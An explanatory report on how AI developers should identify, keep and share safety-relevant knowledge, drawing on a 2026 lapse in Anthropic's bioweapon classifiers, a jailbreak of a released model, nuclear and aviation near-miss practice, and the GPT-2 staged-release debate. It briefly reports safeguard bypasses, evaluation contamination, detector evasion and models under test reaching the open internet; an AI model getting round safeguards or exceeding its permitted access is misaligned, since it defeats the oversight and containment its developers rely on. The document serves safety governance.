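# Identifying and protecting safety-relevant knowledge held by AI developers

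## What safety-relevant knowledge is and how it differs from a trade secret

Safety-relevant knowledge is knowledge whose loss, leak, corruption or concealment could raise the risk of serious harm from AI systems, whatever its commercial value. The companies that build the most capable AI models hold a good deal of it, including how to build such models, how to test them for dangerous abilities, what the tests found, how safeguards fail, and what has gone wrong or nearly gone wrong. Some of this knowledge would help an attacker, and some would help another developer avoid a mistake or let an outsider check a company's claims. Often the same fact would help both attackers and those trying to prevent harm, so the developer has to decide whom to tell and what records to keep.

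Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had to make that decision in 2026. It relies on classifiers, smaller automated systems that monitor a model's exchanges and block those that could help someone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), summarizing the company's August 2026 Risk Report, says that the classifiers did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Outside contractors use these platforms to converse with models and rate their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had this access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A software flag meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so no flagged exchange reached a reviewer.

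However, the raw transcripts survived, and Anthropic used one of its models to search every human turn from the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 came from red-teaming, exercises in which testers deliberately try to get harmful output. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations had potential dual uses. This is only partly reassuring, because the first pass was automatic and staff were unlikely to read any conversation it missed. Anthropic concluded that other undiscovered gaps of this sort were now more likely.

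On 14 August Anthropic published the failure, partly so that other developers would check for the same gap. It also raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", because the February report had not considered the feedback platforms. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), which discusses the 186-page document, also notes the gap and the retroactive change. But Anthropic redacted a different incident in full. One of its own models, which it had asked to write a review, rated that incident among the most informative about the models' alignment and suggested that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version. Outside reviewers sometimes see more than the public does. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that for its work on the February report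 it had a version with five passages that the public text lacks, and a nonpublic supplement of evidence.

### Six kinds of knowledge

Safety-relevant knowledge falls roughly into six kinds. Hazardous research findings are results that could themselves help someone cause harm, such as a worked demonstration that a model can assist with a dangerous step in biology. Evaluation materials are the questions, answer keys, scoring rules, methods and transcripts of a test. A test is easily spoiled, because if its questions get into a model's training data, the model's score no longer measures what it can do. This is called contamination, and the model-written review at Anthropic noted that it had happened to some evaluations.

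Knowledge of safeguards and their weaknesses includes how a protection works and how to get around it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, says that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tooling and safeguard details for its evaluations, and that this access made the work possible. Incident and near-miss records describe events that caused harm, or that could have caused serious harm but did not. These records may become useful only long after the event. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search of stored records for cases in which models under test had reached the open internet. Such a search is impossible on transcripts that the company has deleted.

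The remaining two kinds concern how to build the systems. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, defines algorithmic insights as the novel techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They are strictly an artefact rather than knowledge, since a person can run a model without understanding it, but they belong here because access to them can reveal some of the innovations that went into them (Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, 2026).

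In all six kinds, some of the knowledge is written down and some is tacit, meaning skill and judgement that people have but haven't recorded. One training recipe can exist as code, as internal documentation and as what its developers remember, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that a thief can target each form separately. Knowledge can also be lost, because documents can outlast the people who wrote them but seldom contain everything those people knew. Whoever set up Anthropic's flag presumably understood what it did. The February risk report did not take this into account, because its writers either did not know it or did not think of it, and no document in front of them explained the connection.

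### The trade-secret test and its gaps

Companies already have a legal test for deciding which information to guard. Under the U.S. Code (2021), a trade secret is information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret and that has independent economic value, "actual or potential", because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, breaks this into three elements: the information is actually secret, the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret, and it derives value from being secret.

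The U.S. Department of Justice's *1127. 18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Three*, an archived manual for prosecutors, describes the definition of a trade secret as "very broad", generally covering all types of information, however stored. Under the Ninth Circuit instruction, even facts that an employee has memorised can qualify, but personal skills are an exception. So the law can cover what an engineer remembers about a particular test, but much less of the engineer's skill at running tests.

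Some safety-relevant knowledge may not qualify as a trade secret because it lacks the required economic value from being kept secret. For example, a model under test might nearly reach an outside system, only to be stopped by an unrelated network setting. A record of that near miss may be worth nothing to a competitor, and the same may be true of a safety method that did not work. Either could still qualify, because the statute counts potential value and a competitor might pay to learn which approach to skip. But a company that classifies information by commercial value has little reason to document either one carefully, even though the next safety team would want to know about both.

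A weakness in a safeguard may not qualify as a trade secret. Its owner has an obvious motive to hide it, but the motive may be embarrassment, and avoiding embarrassment is not in itself the kind of value that the statute describes. Arguably, the secret still has economic value because competitors would profit from the bad publicity. If so, the fact that customers and outside testers most need to know would qualify for protection.

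The trade secret test also does not oblige a company to keep information, correct it or pass it on. Meeting the test gives the company a claim against people who take the information. A developer could delete all its incident logs tomorrow without violating any part of the definition.

Conversely, high commercial value does not establish whether knowledge is safety-relevant. A technique that makes training cheaper is close to a textbook trade secret, and its leak would usually hurt the firm that found it, but it is less clear whether the leak would hurt anyone else. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say it is highly contested whether the spread of broad capability improvements is good or bad for society on balance. They distinguish this from the spread of techniques that lower the barriers to weapons of mass destruction.

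### Four questions about harm

A test for safety-relevant knowledge must directly assess the harm that would follow if the developer lost the knowledge, if it leaked, if someone altered it, or if the developer withheld it from someone who needed it. This four-part arrangement is the report's own, but the first three parts correspond to the long-standing aims of information security. Loss is a failure of availability, because people who need the information cannot get it. A leak is a failure of confidentiality, because unauthorised people can read it. Unnoticed alteration is a failure of integrity.

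Withholding needs its own question because the three aims assume that the owner has already authorised the right people. An owner can keep information intact, hidden from outsiders and available to everyone authorised, yet still withhold it from the one person who could have used it to prevent an accident.

| Item | Is it a trade secret? | If lost | If leaked | If altered | If withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
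| Record of a near miss | Perhaps not: secrecy may earn nothing | Nobody can trace the cause or spot a pattern | Little harm after a fix, unless it describes a usable attack | A serious event passes for a trivial one | Other developers repeat the mistake |
| Safety method that failed | Doubtful: value only if rivals would pay to avoid it | Staff try it again | Usually little harm | The method looks sound | Others come to rely on it |
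| Unfixed safeguard weakness | Unclear: the motive for secrecy may be embarrassment | The weakness stays open | Attackers can use it | The repair misses the fault | Testers and users misjudge the risk |
| Technique that makes training cheaper | Yes, if the owner guards it | Mainly a commercial cost | Commercial harm; harm to society contested | Mainly a commercial cost | Usually little harm |

The harm from leaking a fact, and the harm from withholding it, can change within weeks. While Anthropic's classifiers were off, a leak of that fact could have been dangerous, since the company wrote that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got hired at one of its vendors. Once the gap had closed, a leak would hardly have helped an attacker, but silence could have left another developer with the same fault. Confidentiality also affects the ratings in a draft scale that Anthropic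 proposed for jailbreaks, which are techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. One of the scale's four factors is discoverability, on which a technique scores zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and gets the full score if it is public. If a developer labels a fact only once, on the day of discovery, the label will probably be wrong later.

In this case, Anthropic could say that it found no clearly concerning misuse only because the transcripts still existed. Without them, it could have reported that the filters had failed, but could have said very little about what followed.

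Harm from withholding is the hardest to judge from outside, because people who lack the information cannot know what they would have learned from it. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed the August report because it revealed much that Anthropic did not have to disclose, but only on the condition that the company was not silently omitting the worst. A follow-up letter from US Rep. Casar's office (2026) about other security incidents at Anthropic lists questions that he thought the company had not fully answered, including which models and types of evaluation its review covered and whether anyone had warned it beforehand. A legislator plausibly needs to know such things, but does not necessarily need the full prompts and transcripts, some of which might serve as instructions. The four questions therefore have to be asked about each part of a record separately.

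### Sharing, reporting and response

Developers can share what they know in different ways. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, distinguishes three activities that people often confuse in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026). It describes information sharing as a continuing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. This exchange is usually voluntary, runs in several directions and depends on trust. Incident reporting means formally notifying a designated authority that an event meeting set criteria has occurred. It is typically one-way and usually required by law. Incident response means containing an incident and recovering from it. The developer's own teams lead this work, often under time pressure.

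A duty to report incidents does not give the authority receiving the reports the capacity to act on them, and a short deadline may lead companies to report before anyone knows the cause. The Frontier Model Forum is most concerned that reporting could discourage sharing, because companies will tell one another less if they fear that what they say will lead to a penalty, a lawsuit or a competitive loss.

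Events a month later were relevant to that worry. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way round the safeguards of Fable 5, a model Anthropic had released on 9 June 2026, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to raise it with the Treasury secretary, and he did so the same day. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline.

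Amazon's notice to Anthropic was information sharing in the Forum's sense. Jassy's call is harder to classify. By the Forum's definitions it was also sharing, this time with government, because it was voluntary and informal and no threshold triggered it. But its consequences were heavier than those of most formal reports. The parties also disagreed about how serious the finding was. Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) counters that less capable models could find the same software flaws. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's research, says in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the government's reaction was out of line with the research. Whoever was right, companies deciding whether to pass on a finding now have this example to consider.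 The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic undertook to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. This is closer to reporting because an event triggers the notification, but Anthropic made the promise voluntarily and there is no agreed threshold for "significant".

Near misses are a difficult case for any reporting threshold. The Frontier Model Forum argues that many will and should fall below the threshold for formal reports, and that voluntary channels suit them better, because too many minor reports could obscure the serious ones. The argument is reasonable, but the Forum's own members would have to do the reporting. Voluntary reporting would also largely leave it to developers to keep and share near-miss records, and their usual test of value gives them little reason to do either.

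## Keeping and passing on safety knowledge in older industries, before 2019

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had a near miss on 24 September 1977. A relief valve stuck open at the top of the pressurizer, the tank that keeps a reactor's cooling water under pressure. Water escaped and the pressure fell, but the water level in the pressurizer rose. The operators apparently took the rising level to mean that the reactor had enough water, and they interfered with the emergency pumps that were adding more. The mistake did no serious harm because the plant was running at only 9 percent of full power and someone closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes.

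Several people saw that the incident could have been much worse. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor, warned in an internal memo that at full power the core would quite possibly have been uncovered, and he urged the company to send operators clear instructions. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, pointed out the same danger in January 1978. In April an engineer at another utility, the Tennessee Valley Authority, sent Babcock & Wilcox his own analysis, and the company took nine months to reply. One NRC inspector pressed the issue inside his office for about five months without result, then went directly to two commissioners, who met him a week before the accident at Three Mile Island.

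### A lesson that did not reach the operators

Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. On 28 March 1979 its relief valve stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators believed that it had closed. When they saw the water level in the pressurizer rise, they cut the flow of emergency cooling water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Water escaped through the valve for more than two hours, and the core was severely damaged. Even with the valve open, the core would have avoided this damage if the operators had not cut the flow. Little radiation reached the public, but estimates that year put the cost of the accident at $1 billion or more.

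The NRC's *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse* addresses whether Babcock & Wilcox's analyses could have prevented the Three Mile Island accident if operators had received them in time, a question prompted by two newspaper articles. This is plausible because the two events were similar, but it isn't certain because the operators also had poor training, confusing procedures and more than 100 alarms going off in the first minutes.

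The lesson could be lost without anyone concealing it. The NRC published an account of Davis-Besse, but under the heading of valve malfunction and without mentioning that the operators had interrupted the emergency flow. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident at Three Mile Island, and the company did not tell its customers. Utilities and suppliers also had a financial reason to keep quiet, since a report could lead to stricter and more expensive rules. Even a good warning might have been lost at Three Mile Island. The staff who screened reports from other plants had no nuclear background, their summaries sometimes took months to reach the right person, and the training department gave only one two-hour class a year on other plants' experience.

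The NRC's equipment classifications made this worse, because its rules required quality assurance only for "safety-related" equipment, and the relief valve was not classified that way. Investigators learned much of what they knew about the accident from a data recorder that was still at the plant by luck. Babcock & Wilcox had installed it temporarily during the plant's startup and never removed it. The NRC did not require plants to have one.

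The utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, they incorporated it in 1979, before the presidential commission investigating the accident had released its final report. INPO took over the Significant Event Evaluation and Information Network, a programme that, by INPO's account, included utilities, reactor suppliers and engineering firms. Staff screened events from plants in the US and abroad, analysed the important ones and sent out the lessons. In a letter to the NRC, INPO (1982) said the accumulated experience should be "fully accessible to all utilities". The NRC endorsed the network, partly because it spared each plant from hiring a large staff to sift through raw reports.

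INPO also inspects plants. E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* reports that every US utility with a nuclear plant now belongs to INPO, and quotes the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, as saying that INPO's reviews are far more intrusive than the NRC's own. It adds that the country has had no nuclear accident since. That record can't prove that INPO works, because regulation, training and equipment changed over the same period. But INPO did assign someone to make sure that a lesson from one plant reached the others, which nobody had done in 1978.

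### Relearning how to make Fogbank

Fogbank is the codename of a classified material in the W76, a US warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The government made it in the 1980s and later closed the production facility. When the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains the warheads, began to refurbish the W76, it needed to make Fogbank again and found that it no longer knew how.

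The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that NNSA spent $69 million on the production problems. The first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008, which caused logistical trouble for the Navy. Fox News' *Nuclear Warhead Upgrade Delayed Government Labs Forgot How to Make Parts* quotes the GAO's explanation that NNSA had kept few records of the process and almost all the staff who knew how to make the material had retired or left. NNSA might have managed with either good records or a few experienced staff.

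According to the GAO, NNSA had drawn up a strategy to avoid delays and overruns with this material but failed to carry it out effectively. For this reason, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, objected when a journalist presented the delay as evidence of fading technical expertise. The Center took the GAO's report as evidence that NNSA managed the programme terribly, not that it lacked expertise.

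NNSA replied, in a response the Center also published, that difficulties are to be expected when starting production of any complex material, and that retirements had made these ones worse. It said that it had solved them all and that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the original. The two explanations are compatible, because letting the experts go without recording what they knew was a management failure that left a gap in expertise. The Fogbank case also shows roughly what it costs to fill such a gap in favourable conditions, since the organisation had money, some old records and other laboratories to call on.

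### Reporting mistakes without punishment

In aviation, a pilot who has made a dangerous mistake knows something that other pilots need to hear, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, can penalise the pilot for the mistake. Flying's *ASRS* traces the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to 1975, after the crash of TWA Flight 514 drew attention to the lack of an industry-wide way to share information about incidents. The system began work on 15 April 1976 and has since received more than 1.5 million reports, according to the flight-training site Boldmethod.

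The FAA pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System, but NASA runs it. Pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and others can report an incident they were involved in or saw. NASA analyses each report, removes the details that identify people, and publishes findings for the industry and the public. NASA has no power to discipline a pilot. The FAA sits on the advisory committee, but it has promised in its circular on the system not to seek the reports from NASA.

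Two legal protections support this. First, the regulation reproduced in Angle of Attack's *FAR Decoded* bars the FAA from using a report, or information derived from it, in enforcement, except in cases of accidents or criminal offences. Second, if the FAA learns of the violation some other way, the person who reported it may have limited immunity from penalties. CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* lists conditions for this immunity. The person must have sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it, and must have no earlier violation on record from the previous five years. The immunity does not apply if the event shows that the person lacked the competence to fly. The short deadline presumably discourages people from waiting to see whether anyone noticed the violation.

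These arrangements partly answer the Frontier Model Forum's worry that reporting will discourage sharing, because the body that learns from the report is separate from the body that punishes, and the reporter knows the terms in advance. But a voluntary system can't measure how often something happens, because the number of reports also depends on how willing people are to send them. Removing names also makes it harder for an outsider to check an account. And ASRS was built for individuals who fear for their licences, whereas at an AI developer the company would often have the most to lose from a report.

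### Deciding which knowledge is necessary

An organisation has to recognise that knowledge is important before it can plan to keep it. Clause 7.1.6 of ISO 9001:2015, the International Organization for Standardization's quality-management standard, requires an organisation to determine what knowledge it needs to run its processes and to deliver products and services that meet requirements. The organisation must maintain that knowledge and make it available as far as necessary. When circumstances change, it must compare what it knows with what it now needs and work out how to get any knowledge it lacks.

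This is a much better test for safety purposes than the trade-secret test, because it depends on whether knowledge is needed, regardless of its secrecy or market value. The notes to the clause mention lessons from failures and undocumented experience, so a failed safety method or a near miss can count. However, the clause sets no method for deciding what is necessary, and it mainly concerns the organisation's own work, so a company could arguably comply while leaving its competitors to repeat its mistakes. ISO 30401, a 2018 knowledge management standard, goes further by requiring an organisation to deal with outdated or invalid knowledge as well as retain current knowledge.

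In 2006, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) warned in *Risk Management of Knowledge Loss in Nuclear Industry Organizations* that retiring experts were taking knowledge critical to safety with them. Its 2017 update, *Knowledge Loss Risk Management in Nuclear Organizations*, describes a method in which managers give each employee two scores from 1 to 5, one for how soon the person is likely to leave and one for how hard their knowledge would be to replace.

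| Score | Attrition factor: expected departure | Position factor: what the employee knows |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | This calendar year or the next fiscal year | Critical, unique and undocumented; 3 to 5 years to train a successor; no ready replacement |
| 4 | Third calendar year from now | Critical, with some documentation or some duplication elsewhere; 2 to 4 years |
| 3 | Fourth calendar year | Important but documented, or shared with colleagues; 1 to 2 years |
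| 2 | Fifth calendar year | Procedural, with current instructions; less than 1 year |
| 1 | Sixth calendar year or later | Common skills that new recruits already have |

Multiplying the two scores gives the total risk factor. A total of 20 to 25 calls for immediate action, including a plan to retain the person's knowledge. The three lower bands are 16 to 19, 10 to 15 and 1 to 9.

A safety analyst who expects to retire in the third calendar year from now and is the only person who understands an undocumented calculation has an attrition factor of 4 and a position factor of 5. The total is 4 × 5 = 20, so the plant must act at once. If the same analyst expected to stay one year longer, the total would be 3 × 5 = 15, which is two bands lower. Only one possible product, 4 × 4 = 16, falls in the band between. If the analyst expected to stay six years or more, the total would be 1 × 5 = 5, the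 same as for someone who is leaving this year but has only common skills, although losing the analyst would be worse.

The IAEA partly corrects for this by recommending a retention plan for anyone with a position factor of 5, whatever their total score, because people also leave unexpectedly. The scores are best used to rank cases, since a 4 does not mean twice the danger of a 2. They also depend on managers' judgement. The IAEA warns that managers tend to rate their best performers as having unique knowledge, and asks the plant's management team to review the ratings together.

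A retention plan names the knowledge, the person who holds it, the actions to take and the dates. A trained interviewer may question the expert, or a successor may work alongside the expert. The IAEA also tells planners to consider how long the knowledge will stay relevant, how much of it is tacit, and whether the expert wants to share it and the successor wants to learn. One measure of success it suggests is that a plant completes more than 80 percent of its plans. Completed plans are easy to count, but they do not show that the successor can do the work.

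Scoring employees can also miss knowledge that no current job requires. After the Fogbank facility closed, there was nobody in the post to score. The IAEA therefore pairs the method with a review of the whole organisation, which lists the competences needed for present and future work and compares them with the people available. If a unit needs two people with a competence and will soon have one, managers mark it as at risk. The *Nuclear Engineering Knowledge Management Standard* (2024) from Eskom, the South African electricity utility, still bases its risk matrix on the two factors and also covers knowledge that outside suppliers might lose.

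### Tacit knowledge and the uninvention of nuclear weapons

Interviews capture only what an expert can put into words. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used the history of nuclear weapons and the recollections of people who had designed them to argue that tacit knowledge, which experts can't put into words, is crucial to the work. They concluded that if design stopped and the designers had no successors to teach, the weapons would in an important though qualified sense be uninvented. Making them again would be closer to inventing them than to copying them.

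According to an article in The Independent, some scientific procedures depend on skills so specific that even an experienced laboratory scientist can learn them only through personal instruction or long trial and error. Such skills are therefore lost when the people who have them die, unless someone else has learned them. This argument goes against the common view that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented because the physics is public.

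The main reply is that rebuilding a weapon is much easier than inventing it. Unlike the first team, a later team would know that the weapon works, and it would have published physics, surviving documents and far better computers. It could also hire people with related skills from civilian industry. Tacit knowledge is also only one of the obstacles. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis asks how essential it is, and begins by listing other things a state needs, including enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, money and institutions that can manage a large project.

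The disagreement is mostly about how specific the skills are. If a good engineer from another field can supply them, little is lost when the weapons designers retire. The Fogbank case partly supports both sides. NNSA had to relearn a process it had once carried out routinely, as MacKenzie and Spinardi would expect, but it succeeded after about a year's delay. However, Fogbank was only one material in an existing weapons programme, and a country starting again after full disarmament would have much more to relearn.

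Tacit knowledge makes dangerous techniques harder to steal but protective ones harder to pass on. Writing down how to make Fogbank would have saved NNSA time and money, but it would also have created a document worth stealing.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

The IAEA's scales suit knowledge that changes slowly. The top position score is for expertise that takes three to five years to pass on, and the attrition score covers about the next six years. AI methods can change within months, so if a developer spent three years training someone to test one generation of models, the skill might be obsolete before the training ended. Nuclear plants treat how long knowledge will stay relevant as one planning factor among several, but an AI developer would probably have to consider it first and revise its scores every few months. Departures from AI developers are also hard to forecast from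 age and length of service, since many people who leave are nowhere near retirement.

Some old records can stay useful despite fast change. A prompt that defeated a 2023 model may be useless now, but an account of how a team missed a fault can still help after the team has replaced the model. Similarly, the Davis-Besse lesson had little to do with that particular valve.

The other weakness is that an AI developer's rivals hold much of the same knowledge. NNSA could not hire a Fogbank expert from a competitor. An AI developer that loses its best specialist in training methods can often hire one from a competitor or wait for another company to publish something similar, so losing general technical skill is less serious for it than losing the knowledge of how to make Fogbank was for NNSA. But a competitor can't supply the developer's own history, such as why someone set a particular software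 flag or what happened in a failed test.

Competition also makes it harder for AI developers to exchange safety lessons. US nuclear utilities had little to lose by helping one another, and many ran similar reactors, so one plant's lesson applied directly at the next. They also knew that an accident at any plant would damage public confidence in all of them. The instruction that operators needed before Three Mile Island, to leave the emergency pumps running, revealed nothing of commercial value. AI developers sell competing products, and a detailed account of a safety failure may reveal how a company builds its models. An AI version of INPO would therefore have to decide how much technical detail each lesson needs.

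## Deciding what research to publish, 2019 to 2023

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then mainly a research laboratory, announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. AI laboratories commonly released the code and trained model with such a result, but OpenAI withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset because it feared misuse. Synced (2019), an AI news site, called this unusual. OpenAI had little precedent in AI to follow, and those who debated the decision over the next few years took many of their ideas from other fields.

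### True information that can do harm

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had named this kind of problem eight years earlier. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper lists types of these hazards but does not try to estimate how common they are or weigh them against the benefits of knowledge, so the list can help researchers look for possible harms but is not enough to decide whether to publish.

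Some of his types depend on how much detail is disclosed. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details, such as using fission to make a bomb, because a capable team can work out the rest. Merely seeing that someone has succeeded can also make it more likely that others will. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a potent idea that is already public. A person who wants to do harm has countless methods to search through, and a careful public discussion of society's worst weaknesses shortens that search.

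GPT-2 arguably raised all of these. The trained model was data that anyone with a copy could run. Even without OpenAI's code, other laboratories could act on the idea that a larger version of an existing design wrote much better text. OpenAI also drew attention to the misuses it feared by listing them. Secrecy has its own risk, though, because an adversary may infer that a guarded idea is valuable. Bostrom's example of suppression backfiring is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

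Bostrom also distinguishes hazards by who gains from the information. Information creates an enemy hazard when it strengthens someone who may attack, and a competitiveness hazard when it strengthens a rival, who need not intend any harm. The loss of intellectual property to another firm is a special case of competitiveness hazard. A single description of a training method could create both hazards, so when a company withholds one, it is hard to know why.

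### The staged release of GPT-2

The full GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, or learned numbers. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word, using 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), lists the feared misuses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and automated spam and phishing. The company published a technical paper and a small version of the model, 8 percent of the full size according to MIT Technology Review.

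OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field time to discuss the implications, but admitted it was not sure the decision was right. It also quoted its charter, where it had predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing but make sharing safety, policy and standards research more important.

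In February OpenAI had promised only that it would discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it adopted staged release, publishing larger versions over time and studying the effects of each. Meanwhile, it shared the two largest versions privately with partners working on defences.

| Parameters | Public release | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February 2019 | Not reported |
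| 355 million | May 2019 | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August 2019 | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | 5 November 2019 | 6.91 |

The scores come from a Cornell University survey of how credible people found each model's text. Increasing the model's size from 355 million to 774 million parameters raised the score by 0.65, but increasing it again to 1.5 billion raised the score by only 0.19. OpenAI said this small gain made it more inclined to release the full model. In earlier Cornell research, 72 percent of one group judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. A person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist might.

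Other partners looked for misuse directly. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, showing that extremists could adapt the model in this way. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, though it had estimated in August that a deployed system would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99 percent accurate. It published the detector anyway, while conceding that this would help people evade it.

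After nine months OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it had found some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing. This is weak evidence about the full model, because until November OpenAI had published only the smaller ones. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. It couldn't tell from its monitoring alone whether the models had never been very dangerous, the delay had helped, or people had misused them undetected.

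Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, initially criticised the delay, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team released a model in full, he accepted that there were dangers but argued for openness because researchers needed the tools to expose and guard against malicious use. A University of Washington team made a similar argument for Grover, a model it had built to generate fake news so that people could study and detect it. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their version to show that withholding it was futile. One of them objected that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing.

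The students were right that replication was feasible. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters. But nobody had yet publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size, and some capable groups, including the Grover team, had also adopted staged release. So withholding had some effect while others cooperated, but any one group could end that effect by releasing its own model, and by November others had released larger models. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defends the decision to withhold, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

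The complaint about independent research is harder to answer. For most of 2019, outsiders could study OpenAI's largest models only as its partners, and a partner might hesitate to publish unflattering findings for fear of losing access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report on large general-purpose models, proposes a neutral "staged release board" that would choose who gets early access. The board would need a way to make developers comply, but researchers would no longer depend on the goodwill of the company they were examining.

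### Whom a publication helps

OpenAI called its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure". The term comes from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw usually warns the software's maker before publishing. Many of OpenAI's critics also borrowed from computer security. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines whether that field's practices suit AI research. The paper considers only deliberate misuse and sets aside the wider benefits of open science, so its answer is only one input to a decision about publishing.

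They first consider how much a publication helps attackers. It adds little to the danger if attackers already have the knowledge, could discover it themselves or would get it from one another. It also adds little if they can't understand the knowledge or lack the money and skills to apply it. The people who gain most are therefore those who can use the knowledge but couldn't discover it. Who they are depends on what the researcher publishes. A new insight helps strong teams that would have narrowly missed it, code helps weaker teams, and model weights help people who can't afford to train a model.

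Researchers also often justify publishing by saying that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this argument because every group could use it as an excuse. They suggest that researchers instead ask which decision the whole field should adopt.

Defenders also benefit only if the knowledge is new to them and they can apply it. In addition, someone must have the resources to look for a solution, an effective one must exist, and people must adopt it without too much expense or disruption. Software flaws usually meet these conditions. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers are also fairly likely to find the flaw on their own, so publishing it after a short delay tends to help defenders more than attackers.

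Other kinds of flaw are much harder to fix. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. There was no simple and complete remedy short of replacing each building's whole lock system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Nuclear weapons are the extreme case, since instructions for enriching uranium do not help anyone defend against a nuclear attack.

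Shevlane and Dafoe argue that misuse of AI is often closer to the master key than to the software flaw, because it exploits ordinary social habits. They cite criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's trust in a familiar voice, which no software update can fix. Detection may not solve the problem either. Phone companies would have to monitor private calls to detect fake voices, and attackers can adapt their output to a detector. When the Grover team used its own detector to filter out the generated articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect unless the detector was trained on many new examples.

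They add that the defenders would sometimes be large technology companies, which gain least from reading about a discovery because they are the most likely to make it themselves. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would promote misuse more than prevent it in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

They do not assign numbers to any of these factors, so two careful people could apply their argument to the same paper and disagree. The argument also leaves room for AI cases where the software comparison holds. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can fix a safeguard for every user at once, but defenders would have no such quick fix for a new method of imitating voices.

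### Access without a copy

A developer can also let people use a model without publishing it. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes arrangements that let users interact with a system without direct access to its software, so that they can't freely misuse it or rebuild it without its restrictions. The paper starts from the difficulty of releasing only part of a technology. Someone can reveal how many warheads a country has without revealing where they are, but practical know-how is harder to separate into harmless and harmful parts, because users who know enough to run a piece of software can use it for any purpose.

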